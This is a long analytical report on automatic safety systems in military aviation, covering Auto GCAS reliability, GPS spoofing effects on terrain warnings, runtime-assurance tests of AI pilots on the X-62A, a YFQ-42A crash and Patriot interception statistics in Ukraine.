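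In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that it is impractical to test software long enough to show that it almost never fails. To show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take one computer more than 300,000 years. Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because it is a last resort, so it can fail far more often and still prevent most crashes. If F-16 pilots fly into the ground once in 140,000 hours without it, a system that fails one in ten times it is needed would still reduce that to once in 1.4 million hours.

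All these calculations assume that future demands on the system will resemble past ones. This is fairly safe for terrain, because gravity stays the same and the ground does not change in response to earlier saves. Conditions can still change when the Air Force updates the software, moves squadrons or carries new loads under the wings. Each change makes the old record a slightly less reliable guide, but engineers can usually identify the change and test for it.

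The assumption fails differently against an enemy, because the enemy chooses the demands. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack and a defensive system can defeat nine of them. While the enemy tries them at random, the system succeeds 90 percent of the time and may well win the first 12 encounters. Once the enemy finds the attack that works and repeats it, the success rate drops to zero, although nothing in the aircraft has changed. Interception rates in real wars have fallen as attackers adapted. The enemy also learns from each failed attack what not to try again, so a long run of successful defenses may mean that the enemy is about to try something else.

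The F-16's saves do not show whether runtime assurance works against an armed opponent, because success did not depend on an opponent's actions in any of the published cases, even over Syria. We also do not know how a recovery affects an aircraft under fire. A pilot who flies low to hide behind a ridge from a missile's radar may come close enough to the ground to trigger Auto GCAS, and the pull-up would lift the aircraft into the radar's view. The designers respond that the system waits until the ground is the more immediate danger. That is sensible when hitting the ridge is certain and the missile might miss, but the twelve recoveries do not show how often a pilot would survive both.

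### The US Navy and Israel

In 2026, two more air arms decided the evidence was good enough to adopt the system. In September, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that the Navy would begin installing it on its Super Hornet fighters and on the Growler, their electronic-warfare version. On 2 December, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defense ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit it to the air force's F-16s.

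Both purchases are meant to keep aircraft from hitting the ground. The Navy wants fewer cases of controlled flight into terrain, and the Israeli reports describe pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented. The American record is a strong argument for buying the system for that purpose, and people would die if the buyers waited for 149 saves.

The record's relevance to other services depends on the aircraft they fly. A Super Hornet rolls and climbs differently from an F-16, so its version of the system needs its own trajectory predictions and flight tests. Its pilots also spend much of their time near the sea and around carriers. The F-16's saves are evidence that the method works, but they don't test the Navy's software. Israel will fly the system on the F-16, but its pilots are more likely to need it in combat and where satellite navigation is unreliable. If the Navy and the Israeli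 air force publish their flying hours and crashes along with their saves, they will produce better evidence than the US Air Force has made public in twelve years.

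## Terrain warnings under false satellite navigation signals

Israel's F-16s will fly with Auto GCAS in a region where satellite navigation often gives wrong positions. In one month of 2024, false GPS signals affected more than 3,000 civil flights in the airspace around Tel Aviv alone. A terrain map, however accurate, helps only if the aircraft's position on it is correct, and an opponent can interfere with satellite positioning from a long way off.

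### How a wrong position changes the terrain

Let p be the aircraft's horizontal position, z its height above sea level and h(p) the height of the ground at p. The true clearance is z − h(p). The computer only has estimates of position and height, p̂ and ẑ, so the clearance it calculates is wrong by

(ẑ − z) − (h(p̂) − h(p)).

The first bracket is the error in height. The second is the difference in ground elevation between the aircraft's computed position and its true position.

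Suppose a jet is flying at an altitude of 3,000 meters over a plain whose elevation is 500 meters, so it has 2,500 meters of clearance. If false signals place it over a 2,800-meter ridge, the calculated clearance drops to 200 meters. If they give the correct position but an altitude of 400 meters, the jet appears to be 100 meters underground. The opposite errors would hide a real ridge. A false position causes almost no error in the calculated clearance only if the ground is at nearly the same height at the true and false positions, for example if both are over the sea.

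Auto GCAS became vulnerable to false satellite navigation signals when a map replaced its radar altimeter. Griffin and colleagues write that the aircraft's GPS position and heading determine which part of the map the system scans.

### False "pull up" warnings near conflict zones

Jamming blocks satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones that make a receiver calculate the wrong position, height or time. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a notice from the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, describes spoofing as the greater risk. Crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving signals, but a false position may look normal for some time.

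Large-scale spoofing of airliners began in September 2023 over northern Iraq. The best account of the first year is OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), to which 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials contributed. It estimates that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August, with 41,000 affected between 15 July and 15 August. Analysts based these estimates on the positions aircraft broadcast, and could trace about 17,000 of the 41,000 flights to a particular control region. Cyprus had the most, with 5,655, followed by Tel Aviv with 3,228 and Cairo with 2,375. Ankara, Samara and Moscow had roughly 1,000 to 1,200 each.

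Later totals are hard to compare with these. According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, the United Nations' aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, fewer than OPSGROUP's figure for a single month. The agency presumably counted reports, but most spoofed flights go unreported, and a report may also concern jamming. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* gives a US Federal Aviation Administration average of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025. These figures do not establish a trend after 2024, but EASA concluded in July 2026 that interference had become more intense and sophisticated, with more severe effects.

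Airliners carry two kinds of ground warning, and spoofing affects them differently. The basic kind uses a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground directly below, and OPSGROUP found that spoofing did not affect it. The enhanced kind looks ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a terrain database, as Auto GCAS does. It can take its horizontal position from inertial sensors if GPS fails, but it relies on GPS for height. A corrupted height can trigger warnings long after the aircraft has left the spoofed area. Crews heard false "pull up" warnings at cruising altitude, and on some flights the warnings continued until landing because the pilots could not silence them.

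One air traffic control center, which OPSGROUP does not name, received 2,021 reports of interference in the first seven months of 2024 and classified 595 of them as spoofing. It received 36 reports of terrain warnings and eight of climbs that the crew had not coordinated with controllers. Even if all eight climbs were responses to false warnings, most of the warnings did not lead to such a climb, and the crews apparently recognized them as false. Auto GCAS does not give the pilot a chance to recognize a false warning before it moves the controls.

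Obeying a false warning can be dangerous. An airliner at high altitude has little speed to spare, and OPSGROUP received reports of speed falling rapidly into the red range during a pull-up. A sudden climb can also take the aircraft into traffic above it, and EASA notes that terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts in the cockpit. EASA's notice introduces the radio call "GNSS PULL UP" for this situation so that controllers can warn other aircraft.

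Ignoring the warnings is also risky, because one of them may be real. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024), a call for participants, reported that crews were starting to "get used to ignoring EGPWS warnings, that we once ALWAYS followed", referring to the enhanced ground proximity warning system. Auto GCAS's designers tried to prevent the same loss of trust with the nuisance requirement, but in this case the EGPWS software was working as designed.

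OPSGROUP advises crews to prepare about 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before the expected interference. If their airline's procedures allow it, they should switch off the look-ahead warnings at cruising altitude, where terrain is not a hazard. The basic warnings remain on. The warning computer receives GPS data separately, so deselecting GPS in the flight management system does not also protect the terrain warnings, though many pilots believed it did. After leaving the area, crews should wait for perhaps ten minutes of normal readings before restoring the settings. Even then, a receiver that appears normal can still hold false data.

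EASA recommends that crews check their position against ground-based navigation aids and that airlines assess what they lose if terrain warnings become unreliable. It does not consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify a mandatory directive. In their *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), EASA and EUROCONTROL expect interference to persist and rule out a quick technical solution for every aircraft type. The plan's tasks for 2026 include agreeing on a shared procedure for false terrain warnings, which became common almost three years earlier.

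These airliners do not seem to have been deliberate targets. OPSGROUP found no example of a targeted attack on a civil aircraft, and *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, also describes civil aircraft as affected by nearby conflicts but not directly targeted. Most of the interference came from military units trying to stop drones and guided weapons. The false warnings were a side effect, so an opponent who deliberately targeted similar equipment could probably do more.

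### What a fighter has in addition

Military aircraft are better protected than airliners, most importantly by inertial navigation. Gyroscopes and accelerometers track every movement from a known starting point, so they need no outside signal that an enemy could block or fake. But their errors accumulate. The table shows how far wrong the map height could be with a drift of one nautical mile per hour, which is typical for an aircraft system, if the ground slopes in the direction of the error.

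| Time since last good fix | Position error | Height error on a 5° slope | Height error on a 20° slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 31 m | 3 m | 11 m |
| 10 minutes | 309 m | 27 m | 112 m |
| 30 minutes | 926 m | 81 m | 337 m |
| 60 minutes | 1,852 m | 162 m | 674 m |

Drift counts against the nuisance budget of 1.5 seconds. On the steeper slope, drift alone would use up the budget in under three minutes at a descent rate of 20 m/s, and in 27 minutes at 200 m/s. Little drift builds up during a dive: the student over Arizona was out of control for less than half a minute, in which an inertial system would drift by about 13 meters. Auto GCAS could have saved him without GPS if its position estimate had been accurate when the dive began.

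Military GPS receivers can also use encrypted signals, which are much harder to counterfeit than public ones, though an enemy can still jam them. Special antennas can suppress interference, but a European standards group has only just started to evaluate them for civil aircraft, according to EASA and EUROCONTROL.

Terrain-referenced navigation corrects inertial drift without satellites by finding the position where a radar altimeter's measurements along the flight path match the map. Many F-16s carry such a system, called TERPROM. If a jet is at 3,000 meters and the map gives a ground height of 500 meters at its supposed position, the altimeter should measure 2,500 meters. A measurement of 1,600 meters means that the position, the height or the map is wrong. Far out at sea, all nearby positions predict the same measurement, so the comparison cannot reveal a small horizontal error. The altimeter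 also points out of the aircraft's belly, so it is of little use in a steep or inverted dive. The system therefore has to correct the position before the dive, and the aircraft has to rely on inertial navigation during it.

Comparing these sources with GPS is the obvious way to detect spoofing, but the comparison has to tolerate ordinary drift to avoid rejecting good data, so any error below that tolerance goes undetected. The sources may also share hardware. MilitarySpot's *Air Force Releases F-16C Crash Results* (2024) reproduces the official finding that, before an F-16 crashed in South Korea in December 2023, its combined GPS and inertial unit failed in bad weather and the pilot lost his primary flight and navigation instruments together.

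There is little public information about how Auto GCAS uses any of this. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that it "relies on GPS and a digital terrain database". Griffin and colleagues refer to a "high precision navigation solution" but do not discuss jamming or spoofing. It is therefore unclear whether Auto GCAS can continue on inertial navigation alone, for how long, and how large a disagreement between sensors would make it inactive. The Air Force may well have tested all of this, and it would have good reason to keep the results secret, because an enemy could learn from a published tolerance which errors go undetected.

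### Acting on a false position or shutting down

If the monitor accepts a false position, Auto GCAS may pull up to avoid a ridge that isn't there. The 5 g recovery would surprise the pilot, perhaps in formation or during an attack, and he might turn the system off for the rest of the war. A false position over lower ground than the true one is harder to notice. Auto GCAS does not intervene, just as on almost every other flight, so the pilot has no reason to suspect that it would act too late.

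If the monitor detects the problem and shuts Auto GCAS down, neither error can happen, but the pilot loses the system's protection. The "do no harm" requirement favors this outcome. The US Army made a similar choice for civil aircraft near White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where some tests involve spoofing. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in tests there, says the Army put powerful jammers around the edge of the range to drown out the false signals, so that passing aircraft would lose GPS instead of following a wrong position.

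Losing GPS can be dangerous too. On 14 May 2026, a King Air air ambulance flew into a mountain in New Mexico at night while the military was jamming GPS in the area, and all four people aboard died. AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain* summarizes the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. The crew reported losing GPS shortly after midnight. A controller asked for the jamming to stop, and the aircraft's position reports returned to normal at 12:07 a.m. The pilots then said they could see their destination and received clearance for a visual approach. At 12:10 controllers told the military it could resume jamming, and the aircraft hit the mountain five minutes later.

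Investigators have not determined the cause of the crash. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) quotes John Cox, a retired airline pilot, as saying that "the loss of GPS should not result in the loss of an airplane". The crew had other ways to navigate, and a notice had warned pilots about the jamming. It is unclear whether the aircraft had a working terrain warning system, so the crash is weak evidence about such systems. It does show that jamming can add to a crew's workload on a night flight near high ground, when a terrain warning would be most useful.

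The death of the disoriented F-16 pilot in Michigan in 2020 is better evidence for this connection. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* says that his GPS problem began shortly after takeoff and that he decided to realign his navigation system in flight. The U.S. Air Force (2021) investigation report lists fixation and the degraded GPS as substantial contributing factors. If his aircraft had carried Auto GCAS, the same fault that helped distract him might also have deactivated the system. Reliability estimates that treat the pilot's emergency and the system's failure as independent would leave out this shared cause.

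### Faults that an opponent can time

The satellite fault in Michigan was an accident. Engineers can estimate how often such faults occur and reduce the risk with backup equipment. If each of two receivers fails on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. A second receiver of the same type may add almost no protection against spoofing, because the same false signal reaches both. A different kind of sensor, such as an inertial unit or a radar altimeter, helps much more.

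The timing of outages matters as well. At the old crash rate, F-16 pilots flew into the ground about once in 140,000 hours. Suppose random faults make Auto GCAS inactive for 5 percent of flying time. An emergency would then coincide with an inactive system about once in 2.8 million hours. Now suppose an opponent causes the same amount of inactive time but concentrates it on low-level attacks at night, and that half of all emergencies occur during those attacks. The interval falls to 280,000 hours. Pilots would be without the system in ten times as many emergencies, and a maintenance record that gave only average availability would not show the difference.

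The operators at White Sands stopped jamming when a controller asked them to, but an enemy who heard that a pilot was in trouble would have a reason to continue. The enemy could not, however, make the pilot pass out or lose track of the horizon. At the crash rate before Auto GCAS, a thousand two-hour sorties without the system would produce only about 0.014 crashes, or one crash in 70 such campaigns. If combat multiplied that risk by ten, it would be one crash in seven campaigns. Few enemies would jam GPS just to disable terrain protection, but many already jam it to stop drones and guided weapons, and disabling terrain protection as well would take no extra effort.

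False recoveries could be more useful to an enemy than disabling Auto GCAS, since each one disrupts a mission whether or not the pilot has made a mistake. To cause them, the enemy would have to get a false position past the inertial cross-checks and integrity monitors. Tighter checks would make this harder but would also shut Auto GCAS down more often, so an enemy who wanted only to disable it would need less interference.

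## Tests of AI pilots against live aircraft

Since December 2022, the US Air Force has let neural networks fly a modified F-16, with software limits on what they can do and human pilots aboard who can take over. The published results are good evidence that such limits can stop an AI pilot from endangering its own aircraft. They provide much less evidence about whether it would survive a real fight, because no opponent fired a weapon at it.

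### From simulated dogfights to real ones

The flights grew out of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. ACE used dogfighting, or close-range combat between fighters, as a hard test problem for AI. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, held in a simulator in August 2020, software from Heron Systems beat entries from seven other companies and then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The software had learned through reinforcement learning, in which it tried out maneuvers and received points for good results.

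The contest omitted much of what makes a dogfight hard. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, the AI had exact data on the position and motion of both aircraft. A fighter did damage by placing a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide on its opponent, so the AI never had to learn when to pull a trigger. The simulation also left out the safety distance, normally 500 feet, that pilots keep in training. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's software flew straight at its opponents while firing and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision.

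ACE then moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. AI agents, the trained programs that choose the maneuvers, first controlled it in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air.

The Defense Department counted 21 test flights between those two dates, according to DefenseScoop (2024). It is unclear whether that number includes the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* describes all 21 as preparation, while a U.S. Air Force release seems to count the whole campaign. Fortune (2024) reports about two dozen more flights like the first dogfight by May 2024.

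The X-62A began with defensive maneuvers, went on to attacks and finished by flying nose to nose with the other fighter. An Air Force officer said in a video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they could have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds.

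In the dogfights, software "safety trips" restricted how the AI agents could fly and helped prevent collisions with the ground and other aircraft. Shield AI, which bought Heron, gives two of the rules for breaking off a fight in *Autonomy for the World*: the aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft. Onboard safety pilots could disengage the AI, but the Air Force reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

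### What the Air Force released and withheld

The program reported no violations of the training rules. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, declined to say who had won the dogfights because the results were classified. The program also does not seem to have published how often the safety trips intervened. Without that number, we can't tell whether the agents had learned to respect the limits or the trips kept stopping them.

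The figures Shield AI has published are not results of the dogfights. To qualify for live flights, its agents had to win more than 90 percent of the engagements they started as the attacker and lose fewer than 10 percent of those they started as the defender. They presumably met these targets in simulation. A company founder told The War Zone that its AI pilot wins 99.9 percent of engagements, but did not describe the opponents.

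The flights revealed a weakness that had not appeared in simulation. Test pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a stable gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the next round of training, and both precision and safety improved.

The human opponent could maneuver, but his aircraft sent the AI agent all the data it needed about its adversary, according to Search (2025) in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*. This could be fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors may produce megabits of data every second, some of it wrong. Search, an Air Force test pilot, adds that the X-62A did not yet deal with real sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. In this respect the dogfights resembled the tests of Auto ACAS, which also relies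 on a data link from the other aircraft.

### Evading missiles that existed only in software

In the fall of 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin tested whether AI could fly the X-62A out of the way of missiles. In the project, called Have Remy, the aircraft flew real maneuvers against computer-simulated missiles.

Lockheed Martin first trained dozens of agents in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions. The engineers hoped that agents trained in many slightly inaccurate simulations would also cope with real flight. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five of them flew on the aircraft, according to Aerospace America. In about half a dozen flights, they completed more than 100 test points, a figure from Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* (2026).

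A pilot chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The run ended and the crew took over when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded its safety limits. Most of the maneuvers were familiar to fighter pilots. On one run, however, an agent tried to go left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats.

Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes the evasion as successful, but the participants told Aerospace America that they were mainly testing whether behavior learned in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft, rather than whether the aircraft survived. In some scenarios, no escape was possible. The participants agreed that the behavior did carry over.

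This result is useful to engineers, but it does not show how the agents would do against a real missile. A published escape rate would not show that either, because it would depend on how fast and agile the engineers had made the simulated missiles. Random variation in training helps only if the real missile falls within the range the engineers tried, and an enemy has good reason to build one outside that range.

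### The intercepts of April 2026

In the next tests, a project called HAVE HEAT, the AI agent did not need help from the target. The X-62A carried the Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that detects other aircraft by their heat. The agent used the pod's data to steer the X-62A into position behind or near a T-38, a two-seat jet trainer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. A spokesman for the test wing told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that the AI locked onto the targets itself, which people had done in the earlier dogfights.

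An infrared sensor emits no signal that could warn the target, and radio jamming does not affect it. Search notes that the sensor can still lose an aircraft that has little contrast with the sky. HAVE HEAT therefore tested whether an agent could fly on imperfect data from its own sensor, which ACE had not done.

Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin has said whether the T-38 maneuvered freely. Its pilot may have flown straight, followed an agreed pattern or tried hard to escape, and the 27 intercepts would mean something different in each case. The Air Force's own account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026), refers only to "an airborne target". It is safest to assume that the target did little to evade, because a first test of a new sensor would normally start with an easy target and an escape attempt would have been worth publicizing.

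The number of attempts is also missing. If there were 27 and all succeeded, the record would rule out failure rates above about 10.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, but only for targets that behave as this one did. Reaching an intercept position is only part of a fight, and the T-38 could not shoot back. More elaborate tests are due to resume in early 2027, after the X-62A receives a new radar.

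### Holding an aircraft inside its limits

A different set of flights on the X-62A tested the limits themselves. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew a runtime assurance system called Guardrails through 14 scenarios in five flights, and published the results in March 2026. Instead of switching completely to the backup controller, as Auto GCAS does, Guardrails mixes its commands with the pilot's, in proportions that change as the aircraft nears a limit:

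command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the margin that would remain if the aircraft started its backup maneuver now, and β sets how early the system begins to act. When the aircraft is far from any limit, h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. When no margin is left, λ equals 1 and the backup has full control.

Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second toward a forbidden area, and the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it. At λ = 0.25, the aircraft still rolls toward the area, but only at 25 degrees per second. At λ = 0.8, it rolls away at 8 degrees per second, opposite to the pilot's command.

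The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn, left or right, whichever was shorter. This suits altitude limits because the aircraft neither climbs nor descends, and a geofence, an invisible boundary around permitted airspace, because the aircraft ends up pointing back the way it came. The third limit, on g, needed no maneuver because the software blocked commands outside the range from 0.2 to 4 g.

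In the altitude test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then through a floor at 18,700. In another test, he flew straight at the geofence. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary, then resisted his attempts to roll back toward the boundary for about 25 seconds. In the hardest test, the altitude, geofence and g limits were all active, and he tried repeatedly to break them for ten minutes. The altitude and geofence limits held throughout, but the measured g exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than in the model.

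Singletary and colleagues call these inputs "adversarial", and the pilot did mean to break the rules. But he was the primary controller, so every command he gave had to pass through Guardrails before it reached the aircraft. An enemy's commands go to the enemy's own aircraft or missile, and a filter on the defending aircraft cannot change them. In terms of pursuit theory, the tests covered hostile choices of the aircraft's own control u but not the opponent's action w.

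A human pilot also stood in for the AI in these tests. The mathematical guarantee does not depend on who gives the commands, but an AI might find weaknesses that a human would not think of. The guarantee does depend on the aircraft model, which treats the jet as a point and ignores wind. During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the system was not designed to prevent. Near the floor and ceiling, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The researchers list avoiding nearby aircraft as future work.

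HAVE HOLIDAYS was flown in April 2026 alongside HAVE HEAT. According to Kohler, it tested improved safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within operational limits set by the user, and it put another company's AI agent on the X-62A. If the rules work, a commander could change an aircraft's limits before a mission without having engineers retrain its AI. The Air Force has not described the limits or reported how often the rules were triggered.

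### The loss of a YFQ-42A

Software that enforces limits can also be wrong. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. The YFQ-42A is one of two drones the Air Force is testing as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters and take direction from their crews. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) says a joint review by the company and the Air Force traced the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software and resumed flights on 21 May. Its statement does not say whether the autopilot received wrong data or miscalculated from correct data, so reports that someone entered the wrong weight go beyond the official finding.

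The YFQ-42A crash involved a fault in the autopilot, not a failure of an AI pilot. *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flight and is separate from the mission software, which chooses the maneuvers. An AI pilot relies on the autopilot to carry out its commands safely. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander, who runs the General Atomics division that built the drone, says the new autopilot also protects the aircraft by limiting the commands.

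Trimble calls it an inversion autopilot. Such a program starts from the desired motion and works backward through a model of the aircraft to find the control movements that should produce it, so an error in the model leads to the wrong control movements. To pull n g, a wing has to produce lift equal to n times the aircraft's weight. Suppose the autopilot assumes a weight of 5,000 kilograms and the true weight is 4,000. A command at a 4 g limit would then produce 5 g. With the two weights reversed, a command for level flight would produce only 0.8 g, and the aircraft would sink. Feedback from sensors can correct much of the error, but there is little time for that just after takeoff.

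General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours on slower drones. According to Alexander, the new autopilot had made about 43 flights. Runtime assurance depends on the software underneath the AI pilot, and on a new aircraft that software may be almost as untried as the AI.

### The case for fielding AI pilots this way

Despite this crash, runtime assurance is probably the best available way to put AI pilots into service. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said in the ACE video that there was no civil or military way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) calls runtime assurance "the most likely near term path" to certifying advanced controllers until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly.

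The argument is strongest for limits that concern only the aircraft. An aircraft can measure its own height, speed and g, and engineers know how it responds to its controls. They can test the monitor with deliberately bad commands, as the Guardrails pilot did. If the YFQ-42A's autopilot has a fault, they can find it, fix it and test the fix, but they have no such clear way to repair a neural network that behaves strangely once in a thousand flights.

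This also makes development much faster. The ACE teams reprogrammed their agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights. Writing a new safety case for the whole aircraft after every change would have taken up most of those months. Valpiani told Prince, in *The AI Test Force*, that the X-62A's boundaries mean the aircraft and crew "are never really at risk", so it can fly immature software that may perform poorly.

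Even an air force at war flies many hours in which nobody is shooting. Its drones have to take off, join crewed fighters and return over towns and roads. An AI pilot that reliably stays within its limits would be valuable for these parts of a flight, even if it were no better in combat than the software it replaced.

The evidence so far comes from an aircraft that carried safety pilots, which a drone will not have. The safety pilots never took over in the ACE dogfights, which is encouraging. But 21 flights without a takeover show only, with 95 percent confidence, that one would be needed on no more than about 13 percent of flights. A drone program would need a far better record before it flew regularly over people.

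### When a training limit is wrong in combat

The ground and the strength of the wings limit an aircraft in war as much as in peace. A 10,000-foot floor, however, is there to give test crews time to recover, and a pilot who needs to hide behind a ridge has to fly below it. The 1,000-foot separation rule would have forbidden the head-on attacks that Heron's software used to win in 2020. Those attacks may have been a bad idea in a real aircraft, but a monitor built for training would block them even if they were the only way to survive.

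A limit on g-load widens the tightest level turn an aircraft can make at a given speed. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is V²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and the pilot feels 1/cos φ times his normal weight. The table gives the results at 200 m/s.

| Limit | Turn radius | Time to reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 g | 2,350 m | 37 s |
| 4 g, as in the Guardrails tests | 1,050 m | 17 s |
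| 6 g | 690 m | 11 s |
| 9 g, about the most an F-16 can pull | 460 m | 7 s |

An aircraft limited to 4 g needs more than twice as much room and time to turn around as one that can pull 9 g. The limit is reasonable in a test because it protects the crew's safety and comfort. But if a missile were ten seconds away, the aircraft would have time to finish a 9 g turn but not a 4 g turn.

In combat, an aircraft should sometimes exceed even a sound limit. Suppose a violent maneuver has a 5 percent chance of breaking the aircraft but cuts a missile's chance of hitting it from 40 to 20 percent. The aircraft survives 60 percent of the time without the maneuver and 76 percent of the time with it (0.95 × 0.8). On a training flight, the same maneuver would only add a 5 percent risk of losing the aircraft, so the monitor should block it. A monitor that checks only the aircraft's own limits will block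 it in both cases.

Enemies could also learn the limits and exploit them. If a drone always turns away when another aircraft comes within 1,000 feet, an enemy could fly at it to drive it off course or into missile range.

Letting operators change the limits would remove restrictions that make sense only in training. Hobbs and Li recommend adjustable parameters because different missions tolerate different risks. Auto GCAS already has a low-level mode with smaller buffers, and HAVE HOLIDAYS tested limits chosen by the user. But changing a limit in the monitor would not be enough if the AI had also learned to respect the old one. Shield AI's agents, for example, learned their slower approach to a target in training, so they would probably keep it even after an operator switched off every external rule.

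Looser limits also leave less room for mistakes in the model. An overshoot of a fraction of a g did no harm in the Guardrails tests because the limit was 4 g and the aircraft can take about 9 g. With the limit set at 9 g, the same overshoot could damage the airframe. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the tests at the wartime settings, where testing is more dangerous.

Operators would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and the right level depends on the missile. A drone could in principle weigh the danger of a maneuver against the danger of being hit, but it would need to know where the missile is, how hard it can turn and how likely it is to destroy the drone. The X-62A can measure its own g to within a fraction of a g but has no comparable measurement of an enemy's weapon, and none of its published tests exposed it to a real one.

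## Combat records against missiles and crews that adapt

In recent years, Ukraine's air defenses and two American F-16s over Yemen have faced real missiles. Neither case involved runtime assurance, but both provided evidence the X-62A's flights could not, because the people who launched the missiles were trying to win.

Ukraine's main defense against ballistic missiles is Patriot, an American system that tracks an incoming missile by radar, predicts its path and launches interceptors to meet it. Like Auto GCAS, Patriot depends on a short forecast. A missile on a ballistic arc is almost as easy to forecast as terrain, because gravity and air resistance alone determine its path once the motor stops. But Russia's ground-launched Iskander-M and its air-launched relative, the Kinzhal, can steer on the way down. If one turned at 10 g, it would be 49 meters from its predicted position after one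 second and 196 meters after two. Patriot's PAC-3 interceptor has to hit its target directly, so it must keep correcting its course until the last moment.

### The fall from 37 to 6 percent

In the summer of 2023, Patriot crews shot down all of the more than 30 ballistic missiles that Russia fired at Kyiv, according to Defense One (2024). Two years later, the Financial Times found that Ukraine's interception rate fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September, although Russia fired fewer missiles. Its analysis used Ukrainian Air Force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, a London research group, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses* (2025).

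The 6 percent depends on very few interceptions. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian air defense destroys over 10,000 Russian targets in September* says the air force reported shooting down one Kinzhal and two Iskander-Ms or KN-23s, a similar North Korean missile, that month. Three interceptions at a rate of 6 percent imply about 50 launches, so one more would have raised the rate to 8 percent. The August figure is also uncertain, since the air-war monitor of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, puts it at 44 percent.

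Interceptions also come in clusters. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from a British defense institute, covers 179 Iskander-Ms and KN-23s that Russia fired in 50 attacks from June to September 2025. Ukraine intercepted 67 of them, also 37 percent, but over four months. It intercepted none in 36 of the attacks, and 52 of the 67 interceptions came in six attacks. In one of those six, the defenders shot down all eight missiles.

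Suppose a month has 12 attacks, and each has the same 6-in-50 chance of being such a success. The chance of a month without any is

(44/50)¹² ≈ 0.22.

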